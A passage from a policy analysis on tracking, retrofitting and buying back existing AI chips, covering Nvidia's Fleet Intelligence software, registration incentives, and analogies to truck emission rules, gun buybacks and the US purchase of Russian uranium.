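The operator installs the agent on each server, and the agent streams data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On chips that support attestation, the agent also collects firmware measurements signed by the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares these measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, these checks run daily or whenever the operator requests one.

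Release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation list changes that make the tool more useful for audits. Version 1.4 added support for the A100 and two other older models, which the service had previously rejected. Version 1.5 let operators request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature shows that Nvidia issued the report, but the report would omit any server without the tool's agent.

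| Nvidia generation | Example | Inventory through Fleet Intelligence | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin | Yes | Yes |

Fleet Intelligence does not support attestation for the H100, even though the chip has a key and can attest through other Nvidia software. Nvidia may therefore be able to add H100 attestation with an update, which would make a large part of the existing stock much easier to check.

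The release notes also show why a regulator should not treat every anomaly as fraud. An early version of the tool displayed duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200 chips, which in a closed register would have looked like two owners claiming the same chip. The tool also records when a server was last online, but a server that has gone offline may be broken, unplugged or being shipped to China.

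It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence locates a chip. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia's technology could estimate a chip's country from the time the chip took to communicate with the company's servers. On an H100 or A100, the service does not verify a signed reply, so such an estimate would depend on software that the owner could alter.

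### The requirement for neoclouds outside the United States

In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains that partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. It was unclear whether existing partners would also have to enroll.

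On 30 November, Nvidia went further and said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the program as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia's chief executive was due to face questions in Congress the day after the announcement.

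Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is about 1 percent of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

Nvidia's announcement does not mention earlier purchases, so it is still unclear whether the requirement covers chips already delivered. The wording applies to companies rather than to shipments, which suggests that a neocloud would have to enroll every chip it owns. This would be technically possible, since the tool supports the A100. TecnoAndroid (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a timetable nor a precise method for checking locations during audits. A neocloud could plausibly install the agent only on its next order and argue that it was never asked to enroll the chips it already had.

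Nvidia has also disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The nearest precedent is Megaspeed, which blocked some inspections. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators that the company's general counsel had then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A refusal to sell is a serious threat to a neocloud that is still growing, but Megaspeed already had its GPUs, and the ban did not help Nvidia locate them.

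### Security, privacy and feasibility

Nvidia made the best-known security objection in August 2025, when some American policymakers wanted exported chips to have remote kill switches. It said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). Chinese officials also worried about such features, and China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia sold in China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible 'Security Risks' of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

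Fleet Intelligence avoids the worst of this problem because its agent can only read data, not shut down a chip or change its settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it does. Still, the agent is one more program running on every server, and an attacker who compromised its updates might get into many data centers at once.

Publishing the agent's code also makes it easier for a dishonest owner to build a version that reports false data. That version would not let the owner forge a Blackwell chip's signature, but an A100 has no such signature, so on an A100 the agent is mainly useful for honest owners.

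The privacy objection is that Nvidia could learn a good deal about a cloud company's business from the agent, which reports how hard each chip is working and how much power it draws. Some of these customers compete with Nvidia, which also runs a cloud service. Nvidia replies that customers manage their own data and that the agent collects only information about machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. TecnoAndroid points out that European cloud companies still do not know what they would have to send or keep for an audit. A regulator needs much less than the agent collects, and could reasonably ask for only each chip's identity, location and time of last check.

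Feasibility remains a problem for data centers that keep their machines off the internet, such as those with military customers. Their owners would need on-site audits, which the Chip Security Act would also accept. When the tool was still voluntary, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much about smuggling because operators could decline to use it. The new requirement weakens that objection for neoclouds that buy from Nvidia, but not for someone who bought used servers from a dealer.

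A location check does not show who is using a chip, so BIS would still need the operator's customer records to enforce the remote access rule.

### Recalling chips to add hardware guarantees

A more ambitious proposal than showing where chips are would physically modify part of the existing stock. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a series of papers in 2025 on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. A FlexHEG is a security processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could confirm that a training run had followed agreed rules, or block one that broke them.

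*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a recall after its census of existing chips, in which owners would send in "some fraction" of them for a retrofit. Inspectors would visit the remaining chips at random to check that their registered owners still had them and were not using them in a powerful unregistered cluster. Consumer graphics cards would probably be exempt.

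The paper predicts that the census would find nearly all data center chips because a few multinational companies hold most of them. It acknowledges that a government could pressure companies to falsify their records, and that nobody could prove there were no secret data centers. It argues that the missing computing power could be reduced to about what is available from other marginal sources, such as consumer cards. That would still allow a lot of fine-tuning or running of models, but much less training of the largest ones.

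The retrofit is the harder part. Workers would have to take the boards out of service, add the security processor and enclose it with the AI chips, without spoiling the cooling or the connections between chips. Rival governments would also have to trust the workshop. For new devices, the paper suggests testing a random sample of perhaps one in 1,000. If someone had tampered with n devices, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is

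1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is 63 percent for 1,000 devices but only 10 percent for 100. A retrofit workshop would need at least as much checking, because the boards arrive from owners who may have altered them.

Any estimate of the cost is a guess. As an example, the paper supposes that the security hardware might add 5 percent to the chip's cost, or 10 percent with duplicate parts from rival countries. Suppose a retrofit costs 10 percent of the price of a $250,000 server with eight H100s, plus $5,000 for freight and labor. If the server is out of use for four weeks and each chip would have rented for $2 an hour, the owner also loses about $10,800 in rent. The total is about $41,000 per server, or $5,100 per chip. At that rate, retrofitting a million H100s would cost about $5.1 billion.

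A chip with two years of use left could earn about $35,000 at that rent, so the retrofit would cost roughly 15 percent of its revenue. At $1 an hour, it would cost about 25 percent. Governments would therefore do best to recall only the newest chips in the largest clusters. By the time they had agreed on a design and built the workshops, many H100s might not be worth retrofitting.

A recall would do little to stop diversion, because smugglers would not send in their chips. It makes more sense if governments want to limit large training runs later and will need to verify what the biggest lawful clusters are doing.

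### What owners could get for registering

Owners are more likely to accept software, inspections or a recall if registration gets them something they want. No single authority controls all the possible benefits.

| Benefit | Who controls it | Who would gain little from it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster or easier export licenses | BIS | Owners that do not plan to import more chips |
| Priority for new chips | Nvidia and other designers | Owners that do not plan to buy more chips |
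| Warranty, spare parts and updates | Designers and server makers | Owners that use independent repairers |
| The right to resell | The government that writes the resale rules | Owners that run chips until they fail |
| Cheaper insurance or loans | Insurers and lenders | Owners that use neither |
| Eligibility for public contracts | Government purchasing agencies | Companies without government customers |

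Export licenses are probably the strongest benefit for lawful companies in Southeast Asia. BIS already lets suppliers to American-headquartered companies avoid some license requirements if they file monthly reports, so a similar offer to foreign companies that register their existing chips would not be a major change. A company that orders 1,000 chips and rents each out for $2 an hour would earn about $4.4 million in revenue from getting them three months sooner, which would easily pay for an inventory of the servers it already has.

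One Nvidia reseller's reaction suggests that such an offer could work. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which has a regional hub in Malaysia, complained to the trade magazine CRN that the new American rules were time-consuming for honest customers. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence would help those customers get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

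Nvidia controls the benefits that are quickest to offer, and its partner program already rewards enrollment with better access to chips. A government should be cautious about depending on this, because Nvidia makes money from the companies it would have to refuse and could change the program's terms at any time. A license condition would be more durable, and BIS could also apply it to AMD's customers.

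Chip makers could reasonably require registration before replacing a failed chip under warranty, since a repair is already a good opportunity to record the chip. But withholding security fixes from unregistered owners would leave those owners' customers exposed to hackers, and some of the owners may be universities that never heard about the register. Makers could give security fixes to everyone and reserve performance improvements and technical support for registered chips.

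Resale rights would give owners who don't want more hardware a reason to register. If licensed dealers could buy only registered chips, a company replacing its H100s would have to register them to get a good price. Insurers and lenders might also offer better terms, because a registered chip is easier to recover after a theft or a default. But they would need evidence that registration reduces their losses, and a government can't simply order them to charge less.

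Like an amnesty, these benefits would have the least effect on smuggled chips in China, because their holders can't get an American license and probably don't sell to governments that would ask about the chips.

### Trucks in California and cars in London

Vehicle rules show what happens when governments require owners to modify or replace equipment they already use. California's Air Resources Board adopted its Truck and Bus Regulation in 2008 to reduce diesel pollution from vehicles already on the road. The regulation set deadlines by engine age. Owners of many heavier trucks first had to fit a soot filter and later move to an engine that met the 2010 standard. The amended basic schedule for trucks above 26,000 pounds was as follows.

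| Engine model year | Soot filter by 1 January | 2010-standard engine by 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1994 | Not required | 2015 |
| 1994–1995 | Not required | 2016 |
| 1996–1999 | 2012 | 2020 |
| 2000–2004 | 2013 | 2021 |
| 2005–2006 | 2014 | 2022 |
| 2007–2009 | 2014, if not already fitted | 2023 |

The oldest trucks did not need a filter because it made little sense to buy one for a truck that was about to be replaced. A filter typically cost between $10,000 and $20,000. The board estimated in 2008 that the whole regulation would cost the industry about $5.5 billion. The regulation exempted trucks that drove very few miles in California and gave extra time to small fleets and to trucks in areas with cleaner air.

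These extensions annoyed companies that had complied on time. After the board relaxed the rule in 2014, a Fresno trucking firm, John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, sued because competitors could operate more cheaply with old trucks. A California appeals court ruled against the board in 2018, mainly because the board had not properly studied the environmental effects of the change. Chip owners who paid for an early retrofit could have the same complaint if the government later extended the deadline for everyone else.

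At first, California relied on audits and roadside inspections to catch violators. Since 2020, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has refused to register noncompliant trucks under a 2017 law. This rule takes little effort to enforce because owners must renew their registration anyway, and police can easily spot a truck without a valid one.

Compliance was already fairly high by then. Chelsea Preble and colleagues measured exhaust from trucks at a highway tunnel near Oakland and found that the share with soot filters rose from 15 percent in 2010 to 91 percent in 2018. Much of the increase came from new trucks with factory-fitted filters, so it does not show that most owners chose a retrofit.

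The change was faster at the Port of Oakland, where trucks faced an earlier deadline and the port turned away those that did not comply. Preble and colleagues found filters on 2 percent of the port's trucks in 2009 and 99 percent in 2013. When they returned in 2015, some filters had deteriorated, and about 7 percent of the trucks produced 65 percent of the soot. Inspectors would likewise have to test chip retrofits from time to time, because a module may fail after installation or its owner may disable it.

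London's Ultra Low Emission Zone lets owners pay instead of modifying their vehicles. Since 2019, drivers of older cars and vans that don't meet its emissions standard have had to pay £12.50 for each day they drive in the zone. It began in central London and has covered the whole city since August 2023. Cameras read number plates and check them against vehicle records. Vintage vehicles are exempt, and some disabled drivers have a temporary exemption. Transport for London reported that 39 percent of vehicles in the central area met the standard in 2017, and that about 97 percent did across the city in 2024. Ordinary replacement of old cars explains part of the increase, and the city also paid some owners to scrap theirs.

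Both the port and the zone check vehicles at a place their owners need to use. For AI chips, that place is the data center. A government could require colocation companies to accept only servers whose chips are registered, and to check the serial numbers when a tenant installs or removes a server. Landlords have power over a neocloud. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. A company that owns its building would escape this check, so the government would have to inspect it directly.

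A schedule like California's would work well for chip generations. Owners could enroll Blackwell chips within a few months, since the software and keys already exist. H100s could follow once Nvidia supports attestation for them, with on-site audits until then. For A100s, a declaration and occasional inspections would be enough, because a retrofit would be too expensive to justify, as a filter would be on a 1993 truck.

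The exemption for low-mileage trucks would be a mistake for chips. A truck that stays in its garage pollutes very little, but an unused server is the easiest kind to ship abroad unnoticed. Owners should have to register chips in storage as well. They should also have to report sales to buyers outside the scheme, because an owner can meet a retrofit deadline by selling the old equipment elsewhere. Selling a diesel truck to another state stops it from polluting California's air, but selling an H100 to avoid a location check may put it in the hands of the buyer the check was meant to stop.

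## Buybacks of firearms and cars

A government worried about who will buy old, untracked chips could buy them itself and take them off the market. Governments have done this with guns and old cars, but owners tend to hand in the items they value least.

### Compulsory and voluntary programs

In a compulsory buyback, the government makes it illegal to keep an item and pays owners who give it up. In a voluntary buyback, owners may keep the item, so they sell only if the payment exceeds what it is worth to them. The government can pay less in a compulsory buyback because owners who refuse must export the item, disable it or break the law.

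The deadline for claiming payment can differ from the deadline for complying with the ban. By March 2025, Canada had extended its 2020 ban to more than 2,500 gun models. Individual owners could apply for compensation from 19 January to 31 March 2026. Participation was voluntary, but if the courts uphold the ban, owners who did not take part will have to dispose of, export or permanently deactivate their guns without payment.

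Countries' laws differ on whether a government owes owners compensation. A government may choose to pay even if the law doesn't require it, because owners who would lose money have a reason to hide what they have. New Zealand included compensation in the same 2019 law that banned the guns, according to the *Auditor-General's overview* from the Office of the Auditor-General.

A compulsory buyback of AI chips would need a rule that applies to anyone who possesses them, so the United States could order a company in Texas to surrender its A100s but could only offer to buy those of a company in Malaysia.

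### New Zealand bought guns it could not count

After the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019, New Zealand banned many semiautomatic firearms and let owners hand them in for compensation. Owners could instead keep a gun if an approved gunsmith modified it to meet the new rules. The NZ Herald, citing provisional police figures, reported that 61,332 firearms had been collected and destroyed or modified by 13 February 2020.

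Neither the police nor any other agency knew how many of these guns existed when the law changed. The opposition ACT party used a figure of 240,000 in a press release on Scoop, *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish*. If that was right, the program reached about a quarter of them. ACT had opposed the buyback and gave the highest number it could, so the true share may be considerably larger.

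The same release puts compensation at NZ$104 million, or about NZ$1,700 per firearm. The per-firearm figure somewhat overstates the price of a gun, because the money also paid for magazines and parts. Administration added up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice the NZ$18 million police had planned, although the Auditor-General found no wasteful spending, according to 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020). Police took the extra money from their crime prevention budget.

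The Auditor-General concluded that police had managed the program effectively, but called for more work to find out how many owners had complied and whether the country was safer. Without a count of the firearms, compliance was very hard to measure. For AI chips, a government would do better to require declarations before it opens a buyback, so that it knows roughly what there is to buy.

### Canada's declarations

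Canadian owners had declared about 51,000 firearms with a week left in the compensation program (Bronskill, 2026, *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close*). They declared roughly 16,000 more in the last week, almost a quarter of the total. A low count halfway through such a program is therefore a poor guide to the final total.

By 9 June, after officials had processed the remaining cases, the total was 68,793 declared guns. Owners chose to have 67,512 of these destroyed for compensation and to deactivate the other 1,281. Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock* compares the total with an official estimate of 166,555 guns in private hands, which gives a declaration rate of 41 percent. The article is hostile to the program but takes its figures from a government reply in Parliament. Ottawa's earlier estimates ranged from 125,000 to 175,000,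 which would put the rate between 39 and 55 percent.

Even that range may be too narrow. The government estimated that businesses and individuals together held about 180,000 of the banned guns, which leaves about 13,000 for businesses. Yet businesses claimed compensation for 74,073, more than five times as many. Either the two figures cover different sets of guns or the estimate was badly wrong, in which case the figure for individuals could be wrong too.

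The program did not run short of money. Ottawa set aside C$248.6 million for compensation, and businesses had received about C$96.1 million of it, or roughly C$1,300 per firearm. The rest was enough to pay individuals an average of C$1,100 for each of the 136,000 guns the government had budgeted to buy from them. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* found a single entry for payments to individuals in the department's accounts, with no period stated.

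Owners had a good reason to wait. On 19 March, 12 days before the deadline, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban. An owner who cares only about money should wait when

qV > P

where q is the chance that the court strikes down the ban, V is what the gun would be worth to its owner if it became legal again, and P is the compensation. For a gun worth C$2,000 to its owner and a payment of C$1,300, waiting pays if the chance is above 65 percent. A lower court had already rejected the challenge, so few lawyers would have put it that high. But an owner who valued the same gun at C$5,000 would wait for a chance of only 26 percent.

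Waiting also carried little immediate risk. The amnesty that protects owners from prosecution was due to end in April 2022, and Western Standard's *Less than half of banned ‘assault style’ firearms declared* lists extensions to 2023, 2025 and 2026. It now runs until 90 days after the court's ruling, which is expected in 2027. The government has not reopened the compensation offer, but owners who have seen the amnesty extended so often may doubt that the offer will stay closed.

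The same outlet quotes an internal government study from 2023, in which gun owners often called the program wasteful because it did not target smuggling. Lawful cloud companies could fairly make the same complaint about a chip buyback meant to stop diversion.

Gunn Reid reports in *Roughly 38,000 gun owners sign up for Liberal confiscation program* that officials have said the declaration system is "not a registry" and that they will eventually destroy the information. That may have reassured some owners. A chip authority could not promise to destroy its records without losing most of what it wanted, because a record of the chips is more useful to it than the chips themselves.

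### New South Wales and the four-gun limit

After an attack on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people in December 2025, Australia's federal government proposed a national gun buyback. The plan stalled over who would pay and how it should work, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack*. New South Wales, the most populous state, was the first to sign up, followed by the Australian Capital Territory, with 23,000 guns. Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory declined.

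New South Wales now limits most people to four guns, and farmers and sporting shooters to ten. The state began buying the excess at six police stations on 2 November 2026 and planned to add 34 more in December. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reports that about 18 percent of license holders are eligible and that they could return up to 274,000 of the state's more than one million registered firearms. The state and federal governments will split the cost of several hundred million Australian dollars.

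Unlike New Zealand, the state knows whom to contact because its guns are already registered. The firearms registry began writing to eligible owners a week before the scheme started. It is too early to judge the scheme's results.

A limit on numbers leaves the choice of guns to the owner. Someone with seven will presumably keep the four best and sell the other three. The price list allows for some of this by paying A$1,000 for a revolver but only A$450 for an air rifle, according to Infostart's *Gyökeresen átalakítják a fegyvertartást Ausztráliában az antiszemita lövöldözés nyomán* (2026). A later phase will cover guns worth more than A$3,000, with payments of up to A$10,000. Still, the number of guns will probably fall by more than the danger they pose. Sajid Akram, one of the alleged Bondi attackers, legally owned six guns, and under the new limit he could have kept four. (The state has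 separately restricted the type of rifle used in the attack.)

The limit at least makes it harder to replace what the state buys. The prime minister acknowledges in Outlook India's *Australian PM Albanese Announces November Start For Major Gun Buyback Scheme* that Australia had a record 4.1 million firearms in 2025, more than when it ran its large buyback after the Port Arthur massacre of 1996. The increase shows that a buyback has no lasting effect on the total if people can go on buying. It does not prove the earlier program failed, since the population has grown and the total does not distinguish between types of gun.

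| Program | Firearms | Estimated stock | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, by February 2020 | 61,332 collected or modified | Unknown; possibly up to 240,000 | NZ$104 million |
| Canada, individuals, by June 2026 | 68,793 declared | 125,000 to 175,000 | C$58.4 million listed, period not stated |
| Canada, businesses, by June 2026 | 74,073 claimed | About 13,000, implausibly | C$96.1 million |
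| New South Wales, from November 2026 | No totals yet | Up to 274,000 above the limit | Up to A$1,000 for most guns |

### Paying for what would have gone anyway

Owners compare the payment with what an item is worth to them, so a fixed price attracts the least valuable items, which economists call a selection problem. In Canada, the model that owners declared most often was the GSG-16, a small-caliber rifle, with 4,146 declarations by May. Owners may have given up cheaper guns more readily, or many people may simply have had a GSG-16. To tell the difference, the government would need to know how many of each model existed.

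A buyback at a fixed price can attract mainly the items that are worth least. Suppose a government offers $3,000 for any running car more than 15 years old. The owner of a well-kept car worth $6,000 ignores the offer, while the owner of a $500 car with a failing gearbox accepts it. Many of the cars that the government buys would have gone to a scrapyard within months anyway.

A better measure than the price is the cost per additional unit removed:

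cost per additional unit = total payment / (units removed − units that would have gone anyway)

If the government buys 10,000 cars and owners would have scrapped 6,000 of them within a year, then

(10,000 × $3,000) / (10,000 − 6,000) = $7,500

Each additional car has cost two and a half times the advertised price. The result depends heavily on the period over which cars are counted. After five years, owners might have scrapped all 10,000 cars anyway, and the program would have removed no additional cars.

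For goods that wear out, it can make more sense to count the years of use a program prevents. Suppose the 6,000 cars would have lasted another six months on average and the other 4,000 another three years. The program then prevents 3,000 + 12,000 = 15,000 years of driving, at a cost of $2,000 for each year prevented. This still assumes that nobody replaces the scrapped cars with other old ones.

A fixed buyback price can also become too generous as the market falls. When Tesla cut the price of its new cars, used ones lost 25 to 30 percent of their value per year, according to *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. If a buyback had promised a fixed sum for those cars, owners would have rushed to accept it. *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that new generations of AI chips, which arrive every 12 to 18 months, put similar pressure on the value of old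 ones.

### What used AI chips cost

Nobody publishes reliable sale prices for used AI chips. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) warns that most available figures are asking prices, which vary with a chip's condition and the type of seller. Asking prices for the A100 differ by a factor of ten.

At the low end, Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* mentions a used board with eight A100s at about $14,500, or $1,800 per chip. In October 2026 an equipment dealer listed a decommissioned cluster with 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* values the chips alone at roughly $24 million, or $2,500 each. Refurbished A100s from specialist dealers start at about $7,800, and Philpot found the higher-memory version for as much as $18,900.

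Chip prices are different in China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports A100 servers at up to $82,000, or about $10,000 per chip if a server has the usual eight.

| Chip and source of the price | Price per chip | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, used board on eBay | $1,800 | $180 million |
| A100, estimate for the eBay cluster | $2,500 | $250 million |
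| A100, refurbished by a dealer | $7,800 | $780 million |
| A100, server sold in China | $10,250 | $1.03 billion |
| A100 with more memory, highest listing | $18,900 | $1.89 billion |
| H100, used eight-chip server | $18,750 to $22,500 | $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion |

The cost would probably be higher than the table shows, because an order for 100,000 chips would push up the price. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that a new marketplace for used H100s and A100s had received requests for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips (*Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). A government would be bidding against these buyers.

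The cost of a buyback would also depend on its timing. By October, H100 rents had risen 35 percent since January, and even the A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. If the surplus lasts, a buyback in 2027 could be much cheaper than one in 2026. An offer tied to an index of used prices would carry less risk than one at a fixed price.

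### Who would sell

The main sellers of used AI chips are hyperscalers replacing older equipment. According to Philpot, companies that have abandoned AI projects and some Bitcoin miners also sell them. A buyback could therefore reach its target with few transactions. Eleven clusters the size of the one on eBay would supply more than 100,000 chips, while New Zealand's police had to deal with tens of thousands of gun owners.

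Owners whose chips are in use would be harder to persuade. Philpot gives A100 rents of $1.29 to $3.43 an hour. Even at $1.29, a chip rented around the clock brings in about $11,300 a year before electricity and other costs, so a payment of $7,800 equals only about eight months of rent. Owners would mostly offer the buyback chips that are idle, unreliable or due for replacement.

Some of the chips turned in would be broken. Philpot notes that Meta recorded 148 GPU failures among 16,384 H100s during a 54-day training run, or about 6 percent a year if that rate continued. A buyback should test each chip and pay the full price only for those that work. It should still pay a little for broken chips, because otherwise smugglers could reuse their serial numbers on other chips.

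A100 prices vary widely, so if the government offered $7,800 for any A100, dealers could buy them on eBay for $2,500 and resell them to the government. The government could prevent most of this by limiting the offer to chips, identified by serial number, that the seller already owned on the day of the announcement.

### What 100,000 chips would achieve

A buyback of old chips would barely reduce the world's computing power. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of the H100's, so buying 100,000 A100s would remove the equivalent of about 31,500 H100s. If the world's stock was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and grew by Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 during 2026, it gained about 82,000 a day. At that rate, new chips would replace the purchased A100s in less than half a day.

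A buyback makes more sense if it is meant to keep particular chips away from buyers who want to avoid tracking. The A100 is a reasonable candidate because Nvidia's monitoring service does not support attestation for it. But most of the chips the program bought would never have reached such buyers anyway.

Suppose the government pays $7,800 each for 100,000 A100s. Without the program, owners would have scrapped 30,000 of them and sold or kept 60,000 in ways that left them on a register. The other 10,000 would have disappeared from view. If the aim is only to remove untracked chips, the cost of each is

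$780 million / (100,000 − 90,000) = $78,000

That is ten times the advertised price and would buy several used H100s. The figure of 10,000 is invented and may well be too high, because an owner who plans to sell to a smuggler can expect a better offer.

A buyback would have to compete with high resale prices, most clearly for newer chips. Washington Post reporters found servers with eight B300s on sale in Shenzhen for $3 million to $3.4 million, compared with $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. A government that offered the American price would get none of them. If it offered the Chinese price, a seller could use the proceeds to buy about five more servers at the American price.

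At the Chinese prices, A100 servers cost roughly $33,000 per H100-equivalent and B300 servers roughly $110,000. Buying back the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have diverted would therefore cost about $21 billion to $73 billion, even if the purchases did not raise prices. It would also strongly encourage more smuggling.

### Resale, trade-in and restocking

Governments usually destroy the guns they buy back, because they want fewer guns. A government that only wants to know where chips are does not need to destroy them. It could test the 100,000 A100s, enter them in the register and resell them to buyers who accept inspections. If they sold for an average of $6,000 each, the net cost would fall from $780 million to $180 million, plus handling costs. In the example above, this would reduce the cost of each chip kept from disappearing from $78,000 to $18,000.

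Reselling the chips would also help buyers who depend on used hardware. Philpot lists research institutions, smaller companies and firms in places where new chips are hard to get. If the government scrapped 100,000 working A100s, these buyers would face higher prices for the remaining chips, and some might turn to dealers who check their customers less and disclose less about their stock. But each resold chip could be sold again, so officials would have to record later sales in the register. If they could not track those sales, destroying the chips would be safer.

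A trade-in credit would cost the government even less. The owner would surrender old chips and get a discount on new ones that support location checks. At $7,800 per chip, a server with eight A100s would earn a credit of $62,400, or about 12 percent of the price of a $500,000 B300 server. Nvidia might pay part of the credit to win the order, since an owner who sold the old chips privately could spend the money on any hardware.

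Many of these owners would have bought new servers anyway. That matters less than it does with cars, because the government mainly wants to influence where the old chips go. A hyperscaler that was about to auction 20,000 A100s to brokers would return them to Nvidia instead, so repeated resales wouldn't make them hard to trace. Like other benefits tied to new chips, the credit wouldn't influence owners who don't want to buy any.

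Trade-ins would be a poor choice for a government that wanted to reduce computing power. A B300 has about 11 times the TPP of an A100, so a company that traded an eight-chip A100 server for an eight-chip B300 server would end up with about 11 times as much TPP.

Restocking is a different problem when sellers replace their old chips with other old ones. Suppose the aim is to reduce the number of A100s in use. The government buys 100,000, of which owners would have scrapped 30,000 anyway. Some of the sellers then buy used A100s from elsewhere, which keeps another 35,000 chips out of the scrapyard. Those chips also have to come off the total:

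$780 million / (100,000 − 30,000 − 35,000) = $22,300

If the program barred sellers from buying unregistered chips for several years, and they obeyed, the cost would fall by half, to $11,100. New South Wales gets a similar effect from its limit of four guns. A limit on the number of chips would make no sense for a growing cloud company, but the contract could easily require the company to register every chip it buys from then on. The government could enforce this by withholding part of the payment until an inspector had compared the company's servers with its register entries a year later.

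## Repatriation and purchase of nuclear material

The United States can't order a Malaysian company to give up its old AI chips, so it would have to offer something in return. For decades it has made such offers to holders of weapons-usable uranium, usually to pay for the uranium or replace it with a safer fuel.

### Uranium that its holders could keep

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Commercial reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent. Uranium with at least 20 percent counts as highly enriched, and nuclear weapons typically use about 90 percent.

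From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium to research reactors in dozens of countries. The Soviet Union also made more than 1,000 tonnes of it for weapons. After the country broke up, much of this uranium was poorly guarded. A US embassy cable from July 1994, published by the National Security Archive (2014), reported that workers at two Russian weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months.

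Most holders had a legal right to the material. A university could say it needed its fuel for research, and a government could treat its stock as a national asset.

### Megatons to Megawatts

In February 1993, Russia agreed to sell the United States 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads over 20 years. Russia would dilute it to reactor fuel before shipping it. Timbie (2004), in *Energy from Bombs*, gives the quantities for a typical year. Russian plants mixed 30 tonnes of 90 percent uranium with 885 tonnes of 1.5 percent uranium:

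(30 × 0.90 + 885 × 0.015) / 915 = 4.4 percent

The resulting 915 tonnes met about 45 percent of American demand for reactor fuel. The process made sense only as a way to get rid of weapons material. It was a wasteful way to make fuel, because preparing the 1.5 percent uranium took nearly three-quarters as much enrichment work as the finished fuel contained.

The US buyer was USEC, a government corporation that became a private company in 1998. It paid Russia for the enrichment work and collected the money from power companies. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), a report from Congress's audit office, put the deal's expected value at $12 billion, with $8 billion for enrichment and $4 billion for the natural uranium in the fuel.

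The program nearly ended because Russia could not sell most of its natural uranium in the United States. Power companies usually bought uranium from a mine and paid USEC to enrich it. When USEC gave them Russian fuel instead, the mine's uranium was left over, and a 1996 law gave it to Russia as payment in kind. But American uranium producers had filed a trade complaint in 1991, and the settlement limited Russian sales, though it exempted contracts signed before 5 March 1992. Russia was therefore receiving only about two-thirds of the value of the fuel it delivered.

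Russia halted deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999. The two governments settled in March 1999. The United States bought two years' worth of the natural uranium for $325 million and agreed to keep it off the market for ten years. Three Western companies got options to buy most of the later uranium, and Russia could take home whatever they did not buy. Because of the halts and some equipment problems, Russia had diluted about 75 tonnes by the end of 1999 instead of the 94 due under the contract.

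Russia stopped deliveries again in May 2000 because a Swiss company with a claim against the Russian government was trying to seize the payments and the uranium. President Clinton issued an order protecting both, and deliveries resumed.

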